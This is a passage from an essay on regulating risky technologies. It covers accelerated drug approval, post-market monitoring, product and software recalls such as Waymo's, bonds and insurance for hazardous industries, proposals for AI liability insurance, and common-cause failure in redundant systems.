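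It is too early for results. If the median time to conversion has not changed, half of the approvals granted in 2024 will still be waiting for conversion in 2027.

Withdrawing an accelerated approval still requires an FDA decision. The company gets notice and an explanation, the public can comment, and the company can appeal in writing and ask to meet the commissioner. The approval has no expiry date, so the drug stays on sale if the FDA does nothing. Under a sunset clause, the drug would come off sale instead, which would fit the earlier argument for letting permits expire while safety requirements stay. But patients would lose a working drug whenever a trial ran late for an innocent reason, such as slow recruitment in a rare disease. A legislature could soften that by letting existing patients continue treatment after the approval lapsed.

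### Europe's adaptive pathways pilot

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) tried a more gradual version in a pilot called adaptive pathways, inviting companies to submit drugs under development from March 2014. The agency would first approve a drug for a small, restricted group of patients and then widen access in stages, while the company followed a binding plan for collecting evidence. Some of that evidence would be "real-world data", meaning records of ordinary care instead of trial results. Patients and the bodies that advise health systems on which drugs to pay for would also have a say.

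According to EMA's *Adaptive pathways*, companies submitted 62 applications and the agency chose 18 for detailed meetings. Seven had reached formal scientific advice when the pilot ended. EMA's *Final report on the adaptive pathways pilot* (2016) explains that the agency rejected most applications because some plans left no room for expansion in stages, some drugs met no unmet need, and some were too far along to change. Reaching the advice stage does not show that patients got good drugs sooner or that anyone caught the bad ones, although Marchant and Stevens call the scheme "seemingly successful".

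The Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses treatments for the German health system, complained in *Adaptive pathways* (2016) that neither the industry nor the EMA had worked out how to draw reliable conclusions from real-world data. It wanted the agency to pause and rethink. Such conclusions are difficult because doctors choose who receives a new drug, which will look better than it is if they give it to their fitter patients and worse if they save it for sicker ones. The French drug bulletin Prescrire (2016) added that the EMA's report did not disclose which diseases the drugs were for or what sort of trial data the companies would submit. The agency answered that it had intended the pilot as "a learning exercise" (BioCentury, *EMA responds to IQWiG criticism of adaptive pathway*, 2016).

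Anthony Fox, a pharmaceutical physician at King's College London whom Marchant and Stevens cite, replied differently. He called the opposition to adaptive approval unbalanced and asked why the critics had not quantified the harm to patients who had to wait for valuable drugs. His question is fair, but an answer also has to count the people who took drugs that turned out to be useless.

### What early access was worth

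Naci and colleagues attempted the kind of calculation Fox wanted, for patients in Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. They estimated that 178,708 patients received cancer drugs early between 2012 and 2020 and gained about 76,000 years of life by the end of 2022, a large total that averages roughly five months each.

Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68 percent of the gains in survival. Of the 90 approvals, 41 produced no gain, and four more seem to have shortened patients' lives. About 30,000 people (17 percent) took a drug for a use that the manufacturer or the FDA later withdrew, and by 2020 the share had risen to 26 percent. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained; American analysts usually consider $100,000 to $150,000 good value. Melanoma drugs cost about $26,000 per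 year gained and breast cancer drugs $4.5 million.

Slow revision explains part of the breast cancer result. The drugs that extended survival kept their provisional status for 16 months on average, while the others kept it for 36, so most patients who got a breast cancer drug early got one that did not lengthen their lives. When Naci and colleagues capped early access at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the average cost per year of life across all cancers fell to about $179,000. This agrees with the earlier models, in which a revisable rule is less valuable the longer revision takes.

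Naci and colleagues modelled these numbers by applying survival results from trials to Medicare patients, who are often older and sicker than trial volunteers. They assumed no gain where a drug had no survival data, which may understate the benefit. When insurance records did not show which use a prescription was for, they credited it to the use with a survival benefit, which may overstate it. They also left out side effects and quality of life.

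The comparison Naci and colleagues make is debatable, because it assumes the same drugs would have arrived later, after the same trials. Without the fast route, companies could have sold nothing until their survival trials finished, so they would have had a strong reason to run them sooner, and the wait might have been shorter than the study assumes. Other drugs might never have found investors.

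*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) draws a more favourable conclusion from patient records. For most of the drugs studied, patients did better than those on existing treatments. Most of the researchers worked for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs, and the comparison is open to IQWiG's objection about who receives a new drug.

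Cohort studies, which follow a defined group over time, can count withdrawals, time them and estimate how many people took a drug beforehand. The harm a withdrawal prevented is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how many people would otherwise have kept taking the drug, and for how long. For example, if 500 patients a month were starting a useless drug and the FDA withdrew it two years sooner than it otherwise would have, 12,000 people would be spared it. But doctors often abandon a disappointing drug before the regulator acts, in which case the number could be far smaller.

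### How monitoring finds side effects

Confirmatory trials test whether a drug works, but post-market monitoring is often the only way to find rare side effects. A trial of 143 patients has about a 24 percent chance of missing a reaction that affects one person in a hundred, and about an 87 percent chance of missing one that affects one in a thousand. Regulators also know less than they used to when they approve drugs. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) reports a steady decline since 2016 in the number of studies behind each new approval.

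The older method of monitoring approved drugs is voluntary reporting. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send in suspected reactions, and analysts look for combinations of drug and illness that turn up unusually often. In the newer method, analysts actively search insurance claims or hospital records to compare people who took the drug with similar people who didn't. The FDA does this through a network of databases called Sentinel.

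Suppose 100,000 people take a drug that causes liver failure in 20 of them, in a group where one case would be normal. Even if doctors report only a quarter of the cases, five reports of something so rare will attract attention. Now suppose the drug also raises the number of heart attacks in the group from 1,000 a year to 1,200. The 200 extra heart attacks are ten times the number of liver failures, but no single case looks unusual, and few doctors will think to report one. An active search for cases would clearly show the increase.

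The comparison can also show a difference that the drug did not cause. If the people who took the drug were older, they might have had 1,200 heart attacks anyway. Analysts adjust for age and illness as far as the records allow, but the records often omit smoking, diet and mild symptoms. Analysts also have to decide which illnesses to look for. With only 1,000 patients, a large number for many cancer drugs, the comparison would be 12 heart attacks against 10, which could easily be chance. Medical devices pose another problem because insurance claims have often recorded that a patient received a hip implant but not which model.

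Voluntary reports work well for detecting rare and striking reactions, such as the bowel obstructions that followed the RotaShield vaccine in 1999, while active searches are better for detecting small increases in common illnesses. A regulator that relies on only one method will predictably miss the kind of harm that the other detects best.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) reports that 36 of the 52 new cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020 later received a new warning or some other safety action, the first after a median of 2.2 years. Six received a boxed warning, the most serious kind, and two left the market for safety reasons. Most withdrawals of these drugs therefore spare patients the ordinary side effects of a treatment with no proven benefit, and only a few remove an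 unexpectedly dangerous drug.

Of the 13 drugs for which the FDA made safety analyses part of the confirmatory requirement, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active surveillance helps to find harm. It may, but the FDA probably asked for the analyses for drugs it was already worried about. The study had no comparison group of cancer drugs approved in the ordinary way, so the high rate of safety actions could reflect early approval, cancer drugs in general or good monitoring.

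### Who can order a recall, and how much comes back

Withdrawing an approval does not necessarily take a product off the market. Many of the cancer drugs in these studies lost approval for one use but stayed on sale for others, and doctors may still prescribe them for that use. A recall, by contrast, removes or disables products already in use.

Marchant and Stevens describe how Congress gradually expanded the FDA's powers after approval, though unevenly across products. The FDA gained authority to order recalls of medical devices in 1990, food in 2011, and opioids and other controlled drugs in 2018. In 2007 it gained the power to require new safety studies and warnings for drugs on sale. For most prescription drugs, it still has to ask the manufacturer for a recall, with the threat of withdrawing approval, seizing stock or going to court. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration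 (NHTSA) can order a car recall after an investigation, though manufacturers usually start recalls themselves. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which covers household goods, mostly negotiates recalls.

Completion rates, the share of recalled items that are repaired, returned or destroyed, depend mainly on whether the seller can find the owner. Cars have registered owners and get regular servicing, and American estimates of their completion rate have usually been roughly two thirds to three quarters. For household goods, the Consumer Product Safety Commission said in 2017 that consumers had dealt with only about 6 percent of the recalled items in their hands, while shops and distributors had dealt with a far larger share of their unsold stock. The 6 percent figure overstates the danger, because people have already thrown away many cheap products without reporting it. Even so, a recall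 of household goods mostly stops future sales.

In the earlier model of speed and capacity, the completion rate limits *s*, the share of harm that a response can stop. If owners deal with 6 percent of the items and every repair works, *s* for products already sold cannot be much more than 0.06, however quickly the regulator acts.

### Software updates as recalls

A software update seems to solve this problem, because a manufacturer can send it to every vehicle. American law treats an update that corrects a safety defect as a recall, even though the vehicles don't return to a garage.

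In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars, nearly all that it had sold in the United States. NHTSA had concluded that the Autopilot driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and Tesla sent out an update with more warnings. In April 2024, after further crashes involving updated cars, the agency opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. Tesla could easily send the update to every car, but the fix still depended on drivers, because part of it took effect only if the owner switched it on and could be reversed by the driver.

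Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has no such drivers and owns all its cars. On April 20, 2026, one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio with nobody on board. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, the company restricted its whole fleet of 3,791 cars that day and began the formal recall four days later. No physical recall could be that fast. A developer whose AI model runs only on its own servers is in a similar position to Waymo.

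Finding a remedy that works has been harder. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 cars that could drive into closed construction zones on freeways, after at least 13 incidents. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) said the fix was still in development, while Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reported that Waymo had updated the software. The cars returned to the freeways, and between October 1 and November 9 they had 11 more incidents in closed lanes, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. California barred them from its freeways, Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide, and on November 19 it filed a new recall for 4,488 cars. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported the next day that Waymo had no remedy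 yet.

In the meantime, the halt to freeway driving protects people. It is a cruder but more reliable measure than an update. However, Waymo says its cars have about 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and if that also holds on freeways, the halt will make the same trip riskier for some passengers.

A second recall filed the same day shows that the date of a recall can be a poor measure of how quickly a company responded. It concerned a crash on May 8, in which a car stopped for an officer directing traffic, could no longer detect the officer and drove on into another vehicle. Waymo began updating its fleet in mid-September and finished on November 6, six months after the crash but before the public heard of the defect.

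A recall can have a high completion rate and still have a weak remedy. If garages repair 70 percent of recalled cars and the repair always works, they prevent more incidents than an update that reaches every car but prevents only half of the incidents. Regulators therefore need to count incidents after the update, and someone other than the manufacturer may have to do the counting.

This happened with Waymo's school bus recall. In November 2025 Waymo updated its software because its cars were passing stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, and said the new version outperformed human drivers. The school district listed 19 violations in a letter that month and said at least five had happened after the update (BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*). Waymo filed a formal recall in December. Eleven months later NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 cars, because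 most of the violations it knew of had happened after the company said it had deployed the remedy.

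## Financial assurance: natural experiments with bonds and insurance

Waymo could stop its cars and pay for the repairs, but a recall achieves little if the manufacturer has gone out of business. Legislatures address this problem through financial assurance, which requires firms to hold a bond, insurance or a fund that can pay for future harm. American law requires it of hazardous waste sites, petrol stations, oil wells, coal mines and nuclear reactors. Changes in the rules for petrol stations in Michigan and oil producers in Texas have let economists measure whether financial assurance also makes firms more careful.

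### Bonds, insurance, funds and pools

A firm can post a bond by depositing cash with the regulator, which returns the money once the firm has finished the job safely. Firms with little cash usually buy a surety bond instead. They pay a yearly premium to a bonding company, which promises to pay the regulator if the firm goes out of business without cleaning up. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, notes that the bonding company, unlike a liability insurer, will try to recover from the firm what it has paid. A surety bond therefore mainly protects the public against the firm's bankruptcy.

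An industry or its customers can also pay into a dedicated fund. Marchant and Stevens give the example of Superfund, which Congress financed with a tax on petroleum and chemical feedstocks to clean up abandoned waste sites. Members of an industry pool may pay little or nothing until one of them has an accident, and then share the cost.

| Form | Who pays, and when | If the sum is too small |
|---|---|---|
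| Bond | The firm, before it starts, in cash or through a yearly premium | The state pays the rest or leaves the damage |
| Compulsory insurance | The firm, through a yearly premium | Victims bear losses above the limit, unless the firm can pay |
| Dedicated fund | The industry or its customers, through a fee or tax | The fund raises its fee, delays payment or closes |
| Industry pool | Every member, after one has an accident | Victims or taxpayers bear losses above the members' ceiling |

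A bond that is too small also weakens the firm's reason to clean up. Suppose an operator has posted a $25,000 bond for ten exhausted oil wells that would cost $2.5 million to seal. If the operator has no other assets, it loses only the $25,000 by walking away.

### Michigan's fuel tanks

In 1988 the EPA required owners of underground fuel tanks to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Cleaning up a bad leak could cost more than a small petrol station would ever earn, and private insurance was scarce. Many states responded by setting up funds that paid for the clean-up. Owners typically paid about $100 a tank each year, whether the tank was new and double-walled or rusting steel, and a fuel tax covered most of the cost.

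By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund running. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance priced according to risk. In 2004 one large insurer's yearly premiums ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A past leak added 10 to 20 percent to the premium.

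*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared Michigan with Illinois and Indiana, which kept their funds. Its data covered about 236,000 tanks from 1990 to 2003. The table gives the average number of leaks a year per 100 sites, including sites that had closed.

| State | 1990–1994 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
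| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere because federal standards were forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that the switch prevented about 3,200 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

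That figure assumes that Michigan's rate would otherwise have fallen by the same absolute amount as Illinois's. But Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so the federal deadline probably had more effect there. If Michigan's rate had instead fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have ended at 3.50 without the switch, and the switch would have prevented just under 2,000 leaks. The lower estimate seems safer and is still large.

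About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open. At these stations, the average number of tanks over 20 years old did not change in Michigan but rose by 31 percent in Illinois. The other half came from stations that closed. Similar shares of stations closed in both states, but Michigan's closures removed more of the leaky ones. This fits Shavell's prediction that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe that care, since they can easily check a tank's age and construction.

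Private insurance could also have made owners hide leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues doubt this, because a concealed leak could cost $11,000 a day in fines, a buyer would test the soil before purchase, and the state inspected every tank when it was removed. A more serious limitation is that only one state changed its system, so anything else peculiar to Michigan after 1995 would look like an effect of insurance. Yin and colleagues called for replication in the nine states that later closed their funds.

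The state funds also had trouble enforcing their own rules. An EPA official told Yin and colleagues that administrators sometimes paid owners who had broken the technical standards, because refusing could leave fuel in the ground. A related paper, *Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail?*, adds that firms ignore safety mandates when agencies have too few resources to monitor every firm.

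### Oil and gas producers in Texas

Until 2001 a Texas oil producer with a clean record could pay $100 a year instead of posting a bond, and producers chose that option in about three quarters of licence renewals. A law passed in June 2001 removed this option and required producers to post either $2 per foot of well depth or a blanket bond of $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 wells and $250,000 for 100 or more. Nearly all producers who posted a bond bought it from a surety company. Boomhower's 2015 study estimates that a low-risk firm with five wells might have paid $330 a year, and a high-risk firm $2,475 plus collateral.

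*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) uses the rule's staggered start. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and its renewal month depended only on when it had first applied. In any month of the first year, some producers therefore had a bond and others did not yet need one, for reasons unrelated to how they ran their wells.

Many small firms left in the year of the change. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports that 14.9 percent of producers gave up their licences that year, compared with 9.2 percent the year before and 5.5 percent the year after. Among the smallest fifth of firms, the exit rate rose from 16.5 to 28.3 percent, while among the largest fifth it stayed at about 7 percent. Exits did not jump similarly in Louisiana, which had no such change.

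The 2015 study found that the firms that left had committed 42 percent more rule violations per well than those that stayed. For 22 percent of the firms that left, sealing all their wells would have cost more than twice their yearly revenue, compared with 9.5 percent of those that stayed. Firms with so little future income had the most to gain from abandoning their wells.

Among the producers that remained, the smallest 80 percent cut output by about 5 percent when they became bonded. Licence renewals in other years had no measurable effect. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records, though some high-cost production stopped. Boomhower thinks the harm from some of this production may have exceeded its value.

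The environmental record improved in several ways:

- Firms leaving the industry had abandoned about 16 unsealed wells a month before the requirement, and abandoned about three a month afterwards.
- Violations of water protection rules fell by roughly a quarter. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that the fall came from small drillers and that large ones showed no meaningful change.
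- Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of a well's pressure, fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig, or by 51 percent when measured against Louisiana.

The evidence on exits is the strongest because it comes from the staggered renewal dates. The environmental results compare several years before the law with several years after, so other changes could have contributed. The fall in blowouts is particularly hard to attribute to the bonds alone. According to the 2015 study, the small firms that produced a fifth of the state's oil and gas accounted for about 40 percent of blowouts. Eliminating all of those blowouts would have reduced the total by less than the 51 or 69 percent that Boomhower measured, so large producers must also have improved, and the bonds barely affected them.

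A $25,000 bond could not have paid for a blowout, which can cost tens of millions of dollars. The requirement seems to have worked mainly because bonding companies had to decide whether to back each firm, and charged the worst ones several times as much.

### Abandoned wells and mines

Elsewhere, bonds have often been far too small. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of 13 states, bond requirements did not cover the average cost of sealing an abandoned well. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a budget watchdog that campaigns for higher bonds, puts the average bond on federal land before a 2024 reform at $2,122 a well and the average clean-up cost at $71,000. Bonds that covered a company's wells nationwide averaged $671 a well.

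New Mexico sealed a record 114 wells in the year to June 2026 for $28.4 million, or about $250,000 each. According to KANW's *New Mexico plugs record number of abandoned oil and gas wells* (2026), officials credited federal grants for most of the progress, and about 1,600 sites still needed work. The state's eventual bill could be between $700 million and $1.6 billion. KRWG's *Despite new rules, New Mexico's orphaned oil and gas wells multiply* (2026) reports that the number of inactive wells quadrupled between 2016 and 2025.

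Colorado has both bonds and a dedicated fund, but it is still gaining "orphan" wells, which have no solvent owner, faster than it seals them. HPPR's *Colorado losing ground in fight* (2026) reports 994 orphan wells. The state has gained about 300 a year and sealed 161 in the last fiscal year, a record. In September the fund's board raised its yearly fee to $285 for a productive well and $155 for a low-producing one.

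K.P. Kauffman alone could double Colorado's backlog. The company owns about 1,200 wells, most of them idle or nearly exhausted. The regulator has ordered it to post $133 million in financial assurance, or roughly $111,000 a well. The company says in its lawsuits that the state's actions will put it out of business. At $111,000 a well, the fund would need a year's fees from about 700 weak wells to seal one of Kauffman's.

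Macey, Baer and Drall (2026) argue in *Too Liable To Regulate* that such companies often escape enforcement altogether, because a regulator that demands full payment may bankrupt the firm and inherit its wells. Colorado did ask for the money, but only when the wells had little income left to pay for it. If it had required a bond with the drilling permit, income from the wells' profitable years would have covered the cost, and a lender or surety would have refused to back some of the riskiest projects.

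Coal mining has had similar trouble. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* describes dozens of "zombie" mines in Kentucky, where companies have neither resumed work nor restored the land. Federal law has also let large coal companies "self-bond", which means promising to pay for restoration without setting aside money or buying a guarantee from a third party. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion in self-bonds outstanding. Regulators need to collect on a self-bond when the company fails, which is also when the company is least able to pay.

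A shared fund is also vulnerable to the failure of a single operator. In 2020 West Virginia warned a court that the collapse of one mine operator, ERP Environmental Fund, could overwhelm the state's reclamation fund. For wells in the Ohio Valley, the Ohio River Valley Institute's *Filling the Hole Part II* (2025) proposes a fee on current production to clean up old wells, and a separate escrow account for each new well that holds its full clean-up cost.

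### Price-Anderson and nuclear accidents

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because no insurer would cover the worst possible nuclear accident. Private insurers offered $60 million in coverage, a large sum at the time, and the government agreed to add $500 million. Congress has since replaced the government's share with money from the industry, and the act now provides coverage in layers. In 2024, Congress renewed it for forty years.

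1. Each large power station must buy all the private liability insurance on offer, currently $500 million. A pool of insurers provides it.
2. If damage exceeds that, the owner of every large reactor in the country pays up to about $158 million per reactor, plus 5 percent for legal costs, whoever caused the accident. With some 95 reactors, this raises nearly $16 billion.
3. Above roughly $16.3 billion, the companies owe nothing more. The act commits Congress to consider what further action is needed, but it does not guarantee the victims any particular sum.

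Owners pay almost nothing for the second layer in normal years, but the money would arrive slowly after an accident because no owner has to pay more than about $25 million per reactor in a year. The industry would therefore raise around $2.4 billion a year and take more than six years to pay in full. A serious accident might also lead the regulator to close similar reactors, so owners could have to pay while losing income from them.

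No accident has required payments from the second layer. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that compensation for the Fukushima accident would come to nearly 8 trillion yen, then about $70 billion, which is more than four times the American cap.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because the public carries the risk above it without being paid for it. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth $22 million a year per reactor under the rules adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at around $600,000, less than one percent of the cost of generating the power.

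The estimates differ so much because they depend on the probability of an accident that has hardly ever happened. Suppose an accident would cost $100 billion, about $84 billion of it above the cap. If the annual chance is 1 in 100,000 per reactor, the public's expected loss is $840,000 per reactor each year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $8.4 million.

Defenders reply that abolishing the cap would not make a company pay $100 billion that it does not have. Many owners hold each reactor in a separate company, whose assets might be a few billion dollars at most. The pool probably gives victims more money than ordinary liability would. This is a good argument for the pool but a weaker one for the cap, because Congress could keep the pool and still let victims claim whatever a negligent owner has left. The cap also gives investors an assurance that makers of solar panels or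 gas turbines neither need nor get.

### A tax on the new technology

Marchant and Stevens object that financial assurance makes a new technology bear a cost that competing technologies do not, and that it is hardest on small firms that cannot raise the money. They would therefore reserve it for the most dangerous technologies, where there is a credible risk of serious damage.

The cost of a bond or insurance is a harmful tax only if it exceeds the risk the firm creates. A firm that pays a fair premium is paying for damage that its neighbours would otherwise bear. But if the maker of a bacterium that cleans up soil has to post a bond while a company that burns contaminated soil does not, farmers may choose incineration even if it does more harm. Requiring cover from both would remedy this.

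The objection about small firms has better evidence. Boomhower acknowledges that underwriting costs and collateral push the price of a bond above the expected loss, so a bond rule can exclude some worthwhile firms. The problem is worse for firms that no surety will back. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule* (2025) describes a family oil company in Gillette that had to post the full bond amount in cash. If that amount were $150,000 and the firm could have earned 10 percent on it, the bond would cost $15,000 a year, compared with $3,000 for a firm that could buy a surety bond at 2 percent.

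These complaints have political force. In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land for drilling, raised the minimum bond for a company's wells in one state from $25,000 to $500,000. It later moved the compliance deadline to June 2027, and in June 2026 it proposed restoring the old minimums (Bureau of Land Management 2026). The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, cites small operators' concerns about the higher bonds.

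In Texas, though, the firms that left disproportionately had bad records or little money to seal their wells, and output fell only slightly among the small firms that stayed. A legislature can also scale the duty to the risk. New Mexico's new rules offer cheaper blanket bonds to operators with few idle wells, and Price-Anderson exempts reactors below 100 megawatts from the second layer of coverage. The bond for the soil bacterium could start small while sales cover three counties and grow with the area treated.

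### Compulsory insurance for AI developers

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes one of the fullest cases for using liability to reduce catastrophic AI risks. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat the training and deployment of the most advanced systems as abnormally dangerous, so that developers pay for harm even when they took reasonable care. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, in amounts that depend on what their systems can do.

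Insurance cannot cover a disaster that bankrupts the insurer or leaves no court to hear the claim. Weil proposes charging developers for that risk through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose an AI system causes $1 million of damage in a way that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $10 billion catastrophe. The court would add $10 million in punitive damages, the expected damage from the catastrophe. This would give developers a reason to avoid the larger risk, as long as smaller accidents of the same kind come first. Courts would also have to estimate a probability that experts dispute, and American constitutional law limits how far punitive damages can exceed the actual harm.

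Cristian Trout proposes a different solution in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), with the state as insurer of last resort. Developers would have to join a government scheme and pay a risk-based fee, which the government would set by surveying experts, including the developers. Trout suggests using the money for safety research. The risk-based fee matters because Michigan's fund, also a government insurer, charged a flat fee that gave owners no reason to replace a bad tank.

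Legislatures have so far required little financial assurance for AI. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to carry insurance. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, and the EU's new product liability rules cover software but do not require its makers to carry insurance. The clearest mandate covers a narrower product, driverless cars. Companies that test them on California's roads must show that they can pay $5 million in damages through insurance, a bond or their own resources.

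Many insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their coverage. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI liabilities, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business's general liability policy could therefore stop covering its chatbot's mistakes.

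Specialist companies have begun to sell the missing cover. In 2025 the Toronto company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI product performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in San Francisco, audits AI agents against its own safety standard and sells insurance to companies that pass. Their approach is similar to that of the bonding companies in Texas, which had money at risk and had to examine each firm.

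The largest AI developers can buy little insurance relative to the claims they may face. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of its sources said the figure was much lower. A month earlier Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

### Pricing a loss that has never happened

An insurer can sell cover without a record of past accidents if it limits what it might have to pay. If it offers $25 million of cover for $500,000 a year, it breaks even when the chance of a full claim is 2 percent a year, so it only has to judge whether the true chance is comfortably lower. Nuclear insurers did roughly this in 1957, when the industry had almost no accident history. They inspected the reactors and capped their exposure at what they could afford to lose.

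Correlation is harder to deal with. Imagine 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year and will almost never see more than 20. If all 1,000 businesses use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. The average loss is the same, but the insurer needs fifty times as much capital. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a single mistake that led to thousands of claims.

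After the attacks of September 2001, American insurers began to exclude terrorism for much the same reason. Congress responded in 2002 by requiring them to offer terrorism coverage and agreeing to share losses above a threshold. A similar law for AI could keep private insurers covering smaller losses, where they can inspect customers and vary prices, while the state covered correlated losses.

The state would still have to set the fee. Incident reports and test results will gradually help it do so for ordinary failures, as leak records did for fuel tanks. There will be no such record for a catastrophe, so the fee would depend on experts who disagree enormously. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, a 1 in 10,000 annual chance implies an annual fee of $10 million, which a leading developer would hardly notice. A 1 in 100 chance implies $1 billion, which could determine whether the company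 released the model.

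## Redundancy, stockpiles and kill switches: experiments and failures

An insurer whose 1,000 customers all rely on one AI model faces what engineers call common-cause failure, in which things that should fail separately fail together. Physical safeguards have the same problem. A legislature can require a second safety system, a medicine stockpile or a built-in way to disable a product, but each can fail for the same reason as whatever it backs up.

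### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, each of which fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that stops both, such as a flood, these shared causes stop both pumps one time in 1,000. Including the times when separate failures coincide, both pumps fail about one time in 925.

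Engineers call the fraction of failures that share a common cause the beta factor. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), industrial safety standards still use it by default to handle common causes. The table applies it to two and three pumps.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two pumps fail together | Three pumps fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 10,000 | Once in 1,000,000 |
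| 5% | Once in 1,700 | Once in 2,000 |
| 10% | Once in 925 | Once in 1,000 |

When 10 percent of pump failures come from causes that disable every pump at once (a beta factor of 10 percent), a third pump is hardly worth buying. Halving the rate of these shared failures, perhaps by moving one pump to higher ground, helps far more.

The beta factor is hard to measure. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs, it would take several hundred million runs to confirm that they fail together only once in 100 million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs.

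### Programs that different people wrote

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program without talking to each other, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million test cases and compared the answers with those of a version they trusted.

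Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students had not copied from each other, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved versions from both universities. A likelier explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two programmers who never met each write a program. One input in 100 is hard, and each program fails on a random half of the hard inputs and never on an easy one. Each program then fails on one input in 200. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail together on one input in 40,000,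 but they actually do so on one in 400.

One objection to the experiment is that most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson reply that the version by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others. Another limitation is that they tested only one small problem. They concluded only that voting may be less effective than the theory predicts.

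*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. It used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the initial tests. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against an expected 115. Geometry was the main cause. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many measured the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

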